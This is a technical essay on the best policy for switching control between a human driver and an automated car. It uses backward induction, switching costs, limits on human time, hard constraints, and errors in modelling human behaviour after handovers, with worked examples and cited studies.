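Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk. The solution has two trigger prices. The firm enters only above the higher one and leaves only below the lower one, so at prices in between it stays in its current state, whether active or idle. Dixit's numerical solutions show that this hysteresis is significant even when entry and exit costs are small.

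The entry price is higher than the simple break-even price, which is the variable cost plus interest on the entry cost. With the permanent handover the error went the other way, and the simple comparison was too cautious. The difference arises because the ability to reverse a switch makes switching now more attractive, while the ability to delay it makes switching now less attractive. For Dixit's firm the second effect is larger. In the three-step trip waiting has no value, because a handover at t = 1 or t = 2 is never worthwhile. Waiting does have value if the trip has a fourth step. Starting on a clear road, the cost is 4.40 with the machine alone, 4.25 with the option to hand over one step later, and 3.95 with an immediate handover, which is still the best choice.

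*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that, for a broad class of price processes, the band tends to widen as sunk costs rise, while the effect of greater volatility depends on the process. For the car, the band is exactly 2λ2 wide in D, but λ2 also affects D. Raising λ2 from 1 to 1.2 lowers the human advantage at the start of the clear road from 1.165 to 1.127, because later takebacks are penalized more.

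The same behaviour appears in queues. In *Decision Processes with Monotone Hysteretic Policies*, a manager chooses how fast to serve customers, and changing the service level has a cost. The best level therefore depends on the current level as well as the number of people waiting. The paper gives conditions under which the optimal policy is hysteretic and also monotone, meaning that the service level rises with queue length. Plum (1991), in *Optimal monotone hysteretic Markov policies in an M/M/1 queueing model*, proves that a policy with both properties is optimal for a single-server queue over a finite horizon.

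With two controllers, hysteresis needs no special conditions because the derivation of the band assumed nothing about the road, but monotonicity does need them. If the states ranged from an empty road to a traffic jam, a monotone rule would have the machine take over above one traffic density and return control to the driver below a lower one. If the driver were instead better than the machine at both extremes and worse in between, the rule would need more than two thresholds.

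The band also has a counterpart in bandit problems, where someone repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with uncertain payoffs. If switching between arms carries a penalty, the arm already in use is more attractive than an otherwise identical one. *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching* accounts for this by giving each arm one score for continuing with it and another for switching to it.

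### Interrupting an option

Comparing a permanent handover with none is much like a rule in reinforcement learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) study options, which are policies with a set of states where they can start and a condition for ending. The usual procedure is to choose an option and follow it until it ends. "The driver until the end of the trip" and "the machine until the end of the trip" are two such options. Balazadeh and colleagues accept this mathematical description but consider options and controllers conceptually different. Options are usually skills that an agent learns for parts of a task, whereas each controller here acts for the whole task and may not be retrainable.

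Sutton and colleagues study when to stop an option early. At every step, their interruption rule compares the value of continuing with the current option to the value of choosing again, and stops the option if choosing again is better. They prove that the interrupted policy is at least as good as the original from every state, and strictly better wherever there is some chance of an interruption.

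The new policy behaves like the original until the rule interrupts a run. It then switches to a choice that has a higher value than continuing under the original values. Interrupting once and then following the original policy is therefore no worse than following the original policy throughout, and the same argument applies to each later interruption.

In one published example, an agent crosses an open space using controllers that each head for one of seven landmarks. If the agent reaches each landmark on its route before switching controllers, the trip takes 600 steps. Interrupting controllers before they reach their landmarks lets the agent cut corners and arrive in 474 steps. The shortest possible path takes 425.

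The same thing happens in the three-step trip if λ2 is zero. Starting from a clear road, the trip costs 2.46 with the driver alone and 3.24 with the machine alone. Checking again at every step puts the driver in control on clear roads and the machine in control in traffic, which lowers the cost to 1.86, the optimum in this case.

With these two options, the interruption rule is the same as the one Cheng and colleagues analyse, so it too can miss the optimum by ignoring later switches. Suppose the driver's environment cost in traffic is 10 instead of 4, with λ2 still zero. From a clear road, the driver alone now costs 3.9 and the machine alone 3.24, so the rule starts with the machine. It switches to the driver at t = 1 if the road is still clear, for a total cost of 2.36. That beats either controller alone, but the optimum is still 1.86. The optimal policy starts with the driver, because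 the machine can take over as soon as traffic appears.

Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options*, correct this with an algorithm that recalculates the values with interruptions included and applies the rule again, repeating both steps until the values settle, a repetition that backward induction does not need. They prove that the algorithm converges to the best result achievable by changing when the options end. In the modified trip, one more round is enough. Starting with a driver whom the machine can relieve costs 1.86, so the rule now picks the driver at t = 0.

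*When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the guarantee also requires exact values and a fixed policy for choosing among options. In its counterexample, an agent that learns from experience happens to start with an estimate of 0 for an option worth 0.75, so it keeps using a worse option and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. This cannot happen with a known human policy, because the designer calculates the values instead of estimating them from trips.

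The interruption theorem assumes that there are no switching costs. On the original trip, with λ2 = 1, if the rule ignores the switching cost, the cost from a clear road with M in control is 3.10, close to the optimum of 3.075. But from traffic with M in control it is 5.0, compared with 4.8 for never switching, so the guarantee fails. Including λ2 in the comparison restores the guarantee, but then the machine never hands over on the clear road, and the cost there returns to 3.24.

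Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, add a penalty η each time an option ends, for agents that learn their own options. They show that η acts as a margin, so ending an option is worthwhile only if choosing again is better by more than η. With two options, and the better one always chosen, this gives a no-switch band from −η to η in the difference between their values. The penalty is partly meant to keep options from becoming too short. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of this field, warns that an agent allowed to interrupt freely while it learns may end every option after one step. Two fixed controllers don't have this problem because their policies stay the same even if control changes at every step.

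A margin can also vary. Mankowitz and colleagues use one that shrinks the longer an option has been running, but they then guarantee only a local optimum. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) sets the penalty for ending an option equal to that option's estimated lead over the best alternative, or to zero if it has no lead. In a simulated pinball task whose goal moved partway through, this agent succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% for one with a fixed penalty.

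Such a cost would be wrong for the car because it disappears as soon as the other controller is slightly better, and the no-switch band disappears with it. That can help a software agent that only has to change routines, because the cost exists to guide its learning. But a driver has to look up and take the wheel however small the advantage of switching, so λ2 still applies.

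## Pricing human control and switching

The examples so far used assumed values for λ1 and λ2. Backward induction finds the best switching rule for whatever values the designer enters, even bad ones, so the designer needs a reason for the choice.

### What the prices cover

λ1 stands for workload. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues include it because the load that a person can tolerate differs between applications, and they cite the European Union's regulation on the working hours of lorry and coach drivers. λ2 stands for the extra mental effort each time control changes hands. If two patterns of control give the same performance and the same amount of human driving, λ2 makes the one with fewer switches cheaper.

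Banik and Hovakimyan interpret the cost of a takeover more broadly, as cognitive load, attention switching or transition risk. Transition risk is easy to count twice. If the human policy already describes a driver who steers badly just after a handover, the resulting collisions appear in the environment cost, so λ2 should cover only the interruption itself. The cost of an interruption also depends on how it happens. Scerri and colleagues assign a higher cost to a message sent to someone's phone than to a dialog box on the computer they are already using.

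The recursion adds both prices to the environment cost, so all three must be in the same unit. Only their ratios affect the switching policy, because doubling every cost and both prices doubles every value and leaves the policy unchanged. If hitting a car costs 5 and λ1 is 0.2, avoiding one collision is worth 25 steps of the driver's attention. A designer who finds λ1 hard to choose directly may find it easier to decide how many steps of attention avoiding a collision is worth.

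Step length also matters because λ1, unlike λ2, is applied at each step of human control. A designer who changes the model from one-second to half-second steps should halve λ1 and leave λ2 unchanged. Otherwise, the total λ1 penalty for a minute of human driving will double.

Using a single λ2 also assumes that every change of controller has the same cost. Balazadeh and colleagues instead use a table with a cost for each pair of controllers, and note that the right values depend on the application. The table is most useful for larger teams. If a remote operator can also drive the car, switching to an operator who is already watching may have a much lower cost than rousing the driver.

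With only two controllers, the table adds less than one might expect. Handovers and takebacks must alternate, so their numbers never differ by more than one. Suppose a handover costs a, a takeback costs b, and the machine is in control at the start. A run with n switches then has a switching cost of

n(a + b)/2, plus (a − b)/2 if the human is in control at the end.

Shifting part of the penalty from takebacks to handovers therefore matters only because of who is in control when the trip ends. On a long trip, the designer mainly needs to choose the right sum of the two penalties.

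Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a simple rule that ignores these costs and gives the human control whenever the tracking error exceeds a threshold. A drone had to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps, and they averaged the results over 1,000 random starts. The human controller corrected errors faster than the automatic one but used more effort.

| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches |
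|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Optimal switching | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the threshold rule's poor result to unnecessary switches. But the optimal policy switched about twice as often, so I think timing is the better explanation. In their model, the cost of a takeover rises with the drone's distance from its target, and the threshold rule called on the human only when the drone was far away. The rule also ignored the chance that the human would not take over, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the switching cost.

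### From a limit on human time to a price

Designers often find it easier to state a limit, such as the driver being in control for at most B steps per trip on average, than to choose λ1 directly. The limit then determines λ1.

For a switching policy π, let N(π) be the expected number of steps on which the human drives, and G(π) the expected environment and switching costs. The designer wants the lowest G(π) with N(π) ≤ B. Backward induction cannot handle the limit directly, but it can minimise G(π) + λ1 N(π) for any given λ1. Suppose that the best policy at some λ1 happens to use exactly B steps, so N(π) = B. Then for any other policy π′ within the limit,

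G(π) + λ1 B ≤ G(π′) + λ1 N(π′) ≤ G(π′) + λ1 B.

The first inequality holds because π is optimal at this price, and the second because π′ uses at most B steps. Subtracting λ1 B from both ends gives G(π) ≤ G(π′), so π is also the best policy under the limit. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) derives a similar condition for long-run averages and notes that the multiplier, here λ1, is usually interpreted as a price.

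To find the right λ1, the designer can start with a guess and raise it if the policy uses too much human time. This works because a higher price never leads to more human driving. Let π be optimal at λ and π′ at a higher price λ′. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own price:

G(π) + λ N(π) ≤ G(π′) + λ N(π′)

G(π′) + λ′ N(π′) ≤ G(π) + λ′ N(π)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ′ − λ)(N(π′) − N(π)) ≤ 0, so N(π′) is at most N(π). If the policy for λ1 = 0 already meets the limit, λ1 can stay at 0.

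A price found in this way is only right for a particular mix of trips. The switching policy for a given price is optimal from every starting state, but the average time the human is in control can vary greatly with that state. In the three-step trip with λ1 = 0.5 and the machine initially in control, the driver is in control for 2.71 steps on average if the trip starts on a clear road, and for none if it starts in traffic. If traffic becomes more common, the designer has to set the price again.

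### When the limit calls for a random choice

The three-step trip also shows that sometimes no price meets the limit exactly. Suppose the trip starts on a clear road with M in control, and λ2 is fixed at 1 while λ1 varies. At any positive λ1 below 0.561, the best policy gives the human control at once and returns it to the machine in traffic, using 2.71 human steps on average. Above 0.561, the machine drives throughout. Average human time jumps from 2.71 steps to 0, so no price gives an average of one step.

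At λ1 = 0.561 the two policies have the same total cost, and any random mixture of them has that cost too. Handing over in 37% of trips and leaving the machine in control in the rest gives an average of exactly one human step. By the argument above, this mixture is the best policy under the limit. Its environment and switching costs total 2.68, compared with 3.24 for the machine alone.

A mixture of two policies is always enough for a single limit. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites as well known that, in finite problems, some optimal strategy is a random mixture of two deterministic ones, each optimal at some price. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) likewise finds that either a single deterministic policy or a mixture of two is optimal. Beutler and Ross (1985) had studied the single limit for long-run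 averages in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on long-run averages, randomising in more than K states is never necessary. The trip fits this pattern because its two policies differ only in the table entry for a clear road at t = 0 with M in control.

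McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues for deterministic policies because they are predictable, whereas a randomized policy could make a self-driving car change lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on an average is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Backward induction fails because the subproblems are no longer separate, since the human time the rule can use on one branch depends on how much it uses on the others. McMahan's algorithm runs in polynomial time and gets as close to the optimum as the designer wants.

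I don't think the objection to randomness is very strong for switching. The draw can take place once, before the car sets off, and everything after that is predictable. A fleet operator wouldn't need a draw, because scheduling the handover policy for 37 of every 100 similar trips has the same effect. In the three-step trip, requiring a single deterministic policy would lose the benefit of switching, because with an average limit of one step, no such policy does better than the machine alone.

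A more serious problem is that a limit on the average allows large deviations on individual trips. Under the 37% mixture, the driver is in control for all three steps on about 30% of trips. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the same effect with an agent that gains one unit of reward and takes one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right. If the limit is five units of damage in every run, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If the limit is five units on average, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time, and about 16% of runs end with ten or more units of damage.

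If the limit has to hold on every trip, the state must include the number of human steps so far. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that with the running total in the state some deterministic policy is optimal, and that policies designed for an average limit can exceed a strict one by any amount. Adding up arbitrary costs can make the number of states explode, but a count of human steps takes only the values from 0 to B. The switching problem then has 2|S|(B + 1) states, and backward induction works as before. These are the results for the three-step trip, with λ1 left out of the cost because the limit replaces it:

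| Limit on human steps | Best rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hand over at t = 0, take back in traffic | 1.72 |
| 2 on average | The same, on 74% of trips | 2.12 |
| 2 on every trip | Hand over at t = 1 if the road is clear, take back in traffic | 2.52 |
| 1 on average | Hand over at t = 0 on 37% of trips, take back in traffic | 2.68 |
| 1 on every trip | Machine throughout | 3.24 |

### Who drives in the simulations

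Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested the known-policy algorithm on a simulated road with three lanes and ten rows of cells. The car moves forward one row at each step, and whoever is in control steers left, straight or right. An ordinary road cell costs 0, grass 2, a stone 4 and another car 5. The simulations used three types of road:

- **No traffic.** The middle lane is always clear. Each cell in the outer lanes is road with probability 0.4, grass with 0.3 and stone with 0.3.
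- **Traffic in the middle.** The outer lanes are the same, but each middle cell contains a car with probability 0.4.
- **Traffic everywhere.** Every cell is road with probability 0.5, grass with 0.3 and a car with 0.2.

Both controllers estimate the cost of each of the three cells ahead, with some random error, and steer towards the cell with the lowest estimate. The size of the error is 1 for the human and 4 for the machine, so the human is normally the better driver. But if any of the three cells contains a car, the human panics with probability 0.4 and steers into it.

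On the road without traffic, the optimal policy gave the human control most of the time at λ1 = 0.2, but not at 0.6. On the roads with traffic, it gave the machine control whenever a collision was imminent. As the human's error increased across the simulations, the optimal policy used the human less and switched less often. When both prices were positive, the machine drove the whole time once the error reached 3.

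That last result may seem odd, since a human with an error of 3 still judges cells better than a machine with an error of 4. A simplified case explains it. Suppose there are only two cells to choose from, one of them clear road, and treat the error sizes as standard deviations. The expected cost of the choice is then:

| Clear road or… | Human, error 1 | Human, error 3 | Machine, error 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
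| Grass | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Stone | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Car | 2.00 | 2.36 | 0.94 |

With an error of 1, the human saves 0.57 when the alternative is grass, which exceeds a λ1 of 0.2 but not 0.6. With an error of 3, the saving falls to 0.09 for grass and 0.27 for stone, so a λ1 of 0.2 leaves little or nothing to offset a switch. When a car is ahead, panic makes the human worse at either error level.

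Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also compared two ways of describing the state. One used the car's position on a particular road, and the other used only the current cell and the three cells ahead. They noticed no difference in the resulting trajectories. The second description is more practical because one solution works for every road of the same type.

In 2022, Balazadeh and colleagues used a similar road but reversed the strengths of the two drivers. Their machine had trained on roads that started without cars, so it was close to optimal there and poor in heavy traffic. The human had an error of 2 and no longer panicked. The penalty for hitting a car was now 10, and the amount of traffic changed slowly along the road. Over many trips, the system learned to leave the machine in control in light traffic and switch to the human as traffic increased. With λ1 and λ2 set to zero, it used the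 human even more often in heavy traffic.

One set of simulations puts the machine in control near other cars, and the other puts the human there. These results are compatible because each allocation follows from the behaviour that the researchers gave the two drivers. The simulations show that the method can exploit a difference in skill if one exists. They don't test whether real drivers panic near other cars or real machines cope badly with traffic, and both papers leave tests with real people to future work.

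### Outcomes that no saving should justify

Minimising expected cost allows any outcome with a finite cost to be traded for large enough savings elsewhere. Suppose a switching policy reduces the cost of driver attention by 0.5 per trip but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. The recursion will select it if the designer has set the cost of a crash below 500,000. Many people would object to making that trade at all. Setting the cost of a crash to infinity doesn't help if both drivers have some chance of crashing, because every policy then has infinite expected cost and the recursion cannot rank them.

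The usual response is to leave such outcomes out of the sum and rule them out with hard constraints. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid states, or actions in particular states, and require that the probability of a forbidden state or action ever occurring be zero. For example, users of their office assistants could forbid an assistant from moving a meeting to lunchtime.

The algorithm propagates constraints backwards, ruling out any action that could lead to a forbidden state and forbidding any state with no remaining actions. After marking these exclusions, it computes values as usual for what remains. Users can also require states or actions, which must occur with certainty. The algorithm prioritizes avoiding forbidden outcomes, then meeting requirements, then expected value. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

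In the three-step trip, suppose the machine isn't approved for traffic and the driver needs time to prepare. The designer therefore forbids the machine from driving in traffic and forbids the augmented state (traffic, M), in which the car meets traffic just after the machine has been driving. A clear road leads to traffic with probability 0.1, so the machine can't drive on a clear road at t = 0 or t = 1 either, because it could reach the forbidden state. The best remaining policy is the permanent handover, which has a cost of 3.46 instead of 3.075.

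The result would be the same if the probability of traffic were one in a billion. The main weakness of hard constraints is that they treat a remote chance the same as a near certainty. If every option carries some risk, Scerri and colleagues' algorithm marks them all as forbidden and chooses between them by the remaining criteria, ignoring which is safest.

The designer can avoid this by limiting the probability of a crash. If a crash ends the trip, the expected number of crashes per trip equals the probability of one, so the designer can treat this limit exactly like a limit on human time. A crash then has a penalty again, but the penalty follows from a stated level of risk instead of a guess. If both drivers sometimes crash, no switching policy can satisfy someone who thinks no level of risk is acceptable.

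Wray and colleagues place a hard constraint on who can drive. Their model lists the controllers that can act in each state, and the list excludes the machine on roads it can't handle. A state is "live" if whoever is in control is on the list, and the model treats every other state as a dead end from which the car can never reach its destination. A policy is strong if it guarantees that the car stays in live states, and a system is strong if its optimal policy is strong.

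In this model, the current controller keeps driving during a transfer, which may fail. The car must therefore begin the handover before it reaches a road that the machine can't handle, and a strong policy needs a safe option in case the driver doesn't respond. Wray and colleagues assume that such an option always exists, which for a car means pulling over.

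## What it means to know the human policy

In the simulations described so far, the researchers knew the human policy because they had written it. For a real driver, the designer has to get the probabilities p_H(a | s) from somewhere, and calling them "known" then makes four separate claims:

1. The action probabilities are right.
2. They depend only on the state in the model.
3. They do not drift over time.
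4. They do not change because control has switched.

If a driver pulls out around 14 of 20 parked vans and brakes behind the other 6, the estimated probability of pulling out is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.10. The true probability could easily be 0.6 or 0.8.

Even exact action probabilities can give the wrong cost if the driver reacts to something outside the model. Suppose the driver pulls out when the opposite lane is free, which is 70% of the time, and brakes otherwise, but the car's sensors don't cover that lane. Braking costs 1, and pulling out costs 0 if the lane is free and 10 if it isn't. This driver's average cost at a van is 0.3. In a model without the opposite lane, pulling out costs 3 on average, so the driver's average cost appears to be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, which is eight times too high.

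The driver may also brake more often after three hours on the road. If this change depends only on the time step, backward induction can handle it with a human policy p_H(a | s,t). But tiredness also depends on how long the driver has been in control, which the switching policy determines.

Finally, records of ordinary driving show how drivers act when they have seen the van coming. A driver who looks up from a phone two seconds before reaching the van may act differently. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume in a footnote, for simplicity, that switching does not change how the human acts.

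### Averages in place of a model

The designer doesn't necessarily need the action probabilities. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues remark that the human policy enters the recursion only through two expectations, the environment cost of the present step and the value of the next state, and that past driving data can supply both. Suppose the records contain n steps that began in state s with the driver in control, and that the i-th of them cost c_i and led to state s′_i. The estimate is then

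q_H ≈ λ1 + λ2 · 1{d = M} + (1/n) Σ_i [ c_i + v_{t+1}(s′_i, H) ].

The rest of the method stays the same. The records don't have to include the driver's actions. At the parked van, the recorded costs average 0.3, which is correct because the outcomes already reflect whatever the driver saw.

These averages are least reliable for rare, high-cost events. If a crash has a cost of 1,000 and happens on average once in 1,000 steps, it adds 1 to the average cost per step. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded steps contain no crash, and the estimate then omits this cost. Backward induction tends to make such errors worse because it picks the smaller of two sums, and so favours the driver in states where the data happen to underestimate the driver's cost.

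### What the records leave out

The average also needs at least one recorded visit to the state. A machine may follow the vehicle ahead more closely than the driver ever would, and a handover at that moment puts the driver in a state with no records. The learning algorithm of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assigns every action equal probability in such states, but only as a placeholder until the driver has acted there.

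The recorded cost of human driving can also be wrong if the driver chose when to drive. Suppose the driver is alert on half of all trips, with a clear-road cost of 0, and tired on the other half, with a clear-road cost of 2. If the driver takes the wheel only when alert, the recorded cost is 0, but a switching policy that calls on the driver regardless of alertness will get an average cost of 1.

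Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that it is absent only if the past decision-maker used nothing but recorded information and perhaps independent randomness, such as a coin toss. In the example, alertness affected both the past decision about whether to drive and the cost. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the similar case of a doctor who chooses a treatment partly by intuition that is not recorded in the patient's chart.

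Confounding can also distort the machine's estimated cost. At the parked van, the driver pulled out only when the lane was free, so the recorded cost of pulling out is 0. A machine that always pulls out, without seeing the lane, would therefore appear to cost nothing, although its true average cost is 3. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't correct this error. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies this situation, in which the new policy lacks information that the old decision-maker had.

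One partial remedy is sensitivity analysis. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the designer assumes a limit on the influence of the unrecorded factors and calculates a range of possible values. In the van example, if pulling out would have led to a loss between 0 and 10 on the occasions when the driver braked, the machine that always pulls out has an average loss between 0 and 3. A machine that always brakes has a loss of 1, so the designer can't tell from the records which is better.

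### The cost of a mistaken belief

Suppose the planner in the three-step trip uses the flattering records and sets the driver's clear-road cost to 0, when the true average is 1. The trip starts on a clear road with the machine in control. The planner's rule gives the driver control immediately and returns it to the machine in traffic, so the driver is in control for 2.71 steps on average, all on a clear road. Each of those steps costs an average of 1 more than planned.

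| Believed clear-road cost of H | True cost | Chosen rule | Expected total | Actual total | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Hand over, take back in traffic | 3.075 | 5.785 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0 | Machine throughout | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.075 |

The planner who overrates the driver loses 2.545 compared with leaving the machine in control. The second row shows the opposite mistake, which loses much less here (0.165) but is harder to discover. When the planner overrates the driver, the cost of the trips is far higher than expected, which is a reason to check the model. A planner who underrates the driver never lets them drive, so the cost exactly matches the planner's expectation and gives no sign of the mistake.

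A small error is enough to change the best rule, because handing over stops being worthwhile once the driver's true clear-road cost exceeds 0.061. But the two rules have nearly the same cost around that point, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

For the general case, let p̂_H be the assumed human policy and suppose that, in every state, its differences from the true probabilities add up to at most e in absolute value. Also suppose that each step costs between 0 and C, including λ1 and λ2. For any fixed switching policy, let V_t be the true expected cost from step t on, and V̂_t the cost that the planner calculates. If the human acts at step t, the error is

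V_t − V̂_t = Σ_a [ p_H(a | s) − p̂_H(a | s) ] Ŵ(a) + the average of V_{t+1} − V̂_{t+1} over the next states.

Here Ŵ(a) is the cost of the present step plus the calculated cost of the remaining steps if the driver takes action a. It lies between 0 and C(L − t). The probability differences sum to zero, so at most e/2 of the probability is on the wrong actions, and the first term is at most (e/2) · C(L − t). If the machine acts, this term is zero. Adding up the terms from the last step back to the first gives

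|V_0 − V̂_0| ≤ (eC/2)(L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = eC · L(L + 1)/4.

The planner picks the rule with the lowest calculated cost. At worst, the calculation makes that rule look too cheap by this amount and the truly best rule look too expensive by the same amount. The chosen rule therefore loses at most

e · C · L(L + 1)/2.

The loss can grow with the square of the horizon because a wrong action at one step can raise the cost of every later step.

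The guarantee is weak unless e is very small. Suppose the driver in the three-step trip drifts onto the verge, at a cost of 4, on one in four clear-road steps, while the planner assumes this never happens. Then e = 0.5 and C = 5.5, and the bound is 16.5, which is the most any three-step trip could cost. Since no trip can cost more than C · L, the bound is informative only if e is below 2/(L + 1), or about 0.002 for a trip of 1,000 steps. A tighter bound holds if the driver's actions affect only the present step, as they do in this example. The range of Ŵ(a) is then 4, and by the same argument the loss is at most 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6.

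The derivation still works if the driver's true probabilities depend on the history of the trip, as long as they always stay within e of the assumed ones, so it covers moderate fatigue and moderate effects of switching. It doesn't cover the driver who can see the opposite lane. In that case the calculated cost is wrong even though e is 0, because the driver's choice carries information about what will happen next.

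### Drivers after a handover

Takeover experiments give direct evidence that switching changes behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, had 15 drivers take over a simulated car in an emergency and steer around an obstacle. The drivers hardly steered for the first second. They oversteered between about two and six seconds, after which their steering became stable. Eye tracking showed that they first scanned the mirrors and the road, then fixed their gaze ahead before steering. Skilled drivers finished this scan sooner than novices.

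If a driver does nothing for the first second after a handover, but the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to pulling out and 0.3 to braking, the absolute differences between the actual and predicted probabilities add up to 2, the largest possible value of e. The error is therefore concentrated in the few seconds after each handover, when even a policy that is accurate for ordinary driving can be completely wrong.

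*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an adaptive driver model with a fixed one. In a simulator, 41 people each took over control 32 times before motorway roadworks, with 4 to 10 seconds' warning. Beforehand they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. The adaptive model included errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to fast-approaching objects and a delay before acting, and it re-estimated the size of each from the driver's latest actions. The fixed model was a simulated "rational" driver with none of these limits.

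In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the changing model warned at least half a second ahead in 89.5% of cases and the fixed model in 41.5%. The figures for warnings at least one second ahead were 80.5% and 12.0%. The comparison shows that an idealised driver is a poor substitute for a real one just after a handover. It doesn't separate the benefit of updating the model from the benefit of including human limits, and it doesn't measure false alarms because every case was a collision.

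Drivers' behaviour also changes before any handover. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, analysed 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use from Mercedes-Benz test vehicles on real roads. Drivers looked at the screen for longer when lane centring was on. In the model that reproduces this pattern, the driver has learned to tolerate more uncertainty about the car's position while the system is steering. The data did not describe the surroundings, so part of the difference could arise because drivers turn lane centring on where the road is easier. But the longer glances fit the takeover results, since a driver who has been relying on the machine starts at a disadvantage compared with one who has been steering all along.

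Some evidence supports the use of manual driving records. *Highly automated driving*, a study of takeover success, cites earlier work in which drivers' takeover manoeuvres closely resembled their responses to hazards in manual driving. In its own critical scenario, annual mileage predicted success, but age and years with a licence did not. These findings are compatible with the others if manual records reliably predict which manoeuvre a driver will choose, but not how quickly and steadily the driver will carry it out.

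Differences between people add to the uncertainty. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and identifies 23 factors that affect how long a driver needs to take over. It also reports that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those measured in simulators, the source of most of the detailed data on the first few seconds.

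### Putting the change into the state

The recursion needs a human policy that depends only on the augmented state. If anything else affects the driver, one fix is to add it to the state. Balazadeh and colleagues note that changing the state representation can sometimes make a history-dependent human policy Markov. If the driver behaves differently only in the first step after a handover, the policy p_H(a | s,d), which they also allow, is enough because it can have one set of probabilities for that step and another for later steps.

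In the three-step trip, a less accurate first step works like a higher handover cost. Handing over lowers the cost by only 0.165 compared with the machine alone, so the machine should keep control if the less accurate first step adds more than that.

If each step lasts one second and a driver needs six seconds to settle, two sets of probabilities are too few. The state must also record how many steps the driver has been in control, from 1 to 5, or 6 or more. Together with the case where the machine was in control, this gives 7|S| augmented states instead of 2|S|. With seven human policies and one machine policy, each step of the recursion takes 8|S|² multiplications instead of 2|S|². To model fatigue, the state can include the total number of steps the driver has driven, which multiplies the number of states by at most L.

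Adding the missing variable to the state can help a lot if the car can observe it. For the driver who is alert on half of all trips and tired on the rest, a rule that includes alertness in the state hands over only when the driver is alert. The average cost from a clear road with the machine in control is then (3.075 + 3.24)/2 = 3.16, compared with 5.785 under the mistaken rule. If the car has to infer alertness from the driver's behaviour, the state is partly hidden and the problem becomes harder.

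The state can also include what a person has learned about the machine. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) had people clear a table with a robot over several rounds. Their model assumes that a person who sees the robot attempt an action learns, with some probability, what it leads to, and then responds better to it. The state records which of the robot's actions the person understands. The robot may then do best to fail on purpose in an early round, so that the person learns its limits early enough to benefit. In the experiment, teams performed better with this model than with one that assumes people adapt completely. A switching policy with a similar state could hand over control partly so that the driver learns from it.

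The main drawback of a larger state is that it needs more data. If twenty recorded vans are spread over seven stages since the last handover, each stage has about three. If the records come from purely manual trips, they contain no steps just after a handover.

### When the machine can only advise

In some systems, the person keeps control and the machine only makes recommendations. The human policy then matters in a different way, because it describes what happens when the person ignores the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. In their own model, the person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise acts as before. If the machine recommends what it would do itself, the resulting policy is

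p_A(a | s) = θ p_M(a | s) + (1 − θ) p_H(a | s).

The switching model can treat this as a third controller, A. It avoids the switching cost because the driver never lets go of the wheel. At the last step of the three-step trip, with the driver in traffic, keeping the driver costs 4.5 and a takeback costs 3. If giving advice adds no cost, advising the driver to do what the machine would do costs 4.5 − 2θ. That is less than the cost of a takeback if the driver follows the advice more than three-quarters of the time.

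Advice that would help if a person always followed it can do harm if they follow it only some of the time. In an example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, an algorithm recommends a new treatment that is slightly better than the usual one if the doctor also follows the advice at the next step, but harmful if the doctor then falls back on old habits. With their illustrative discount factor, the advice does worse than no advice unless the doctor follows it at least 95% of the time. They prove that, for any adherence level θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which ignoring partial adherence makes the outcome worse than the person's usual practice by an arbitrarily large amount. The example also shows that past records may not be enough to know the human policy, because the harm depends on what the doctor does after starting the new treatment, and under the old practice the doctor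 never starts it.

Solving an ordinary MDP gives the best advice for a given adherence level θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this advice also has the best worst-case performance if the person's adherence can vary over time and between states but never falls below θ. A designer who isn't sure of θ can therefore use a cautiously low estimate.

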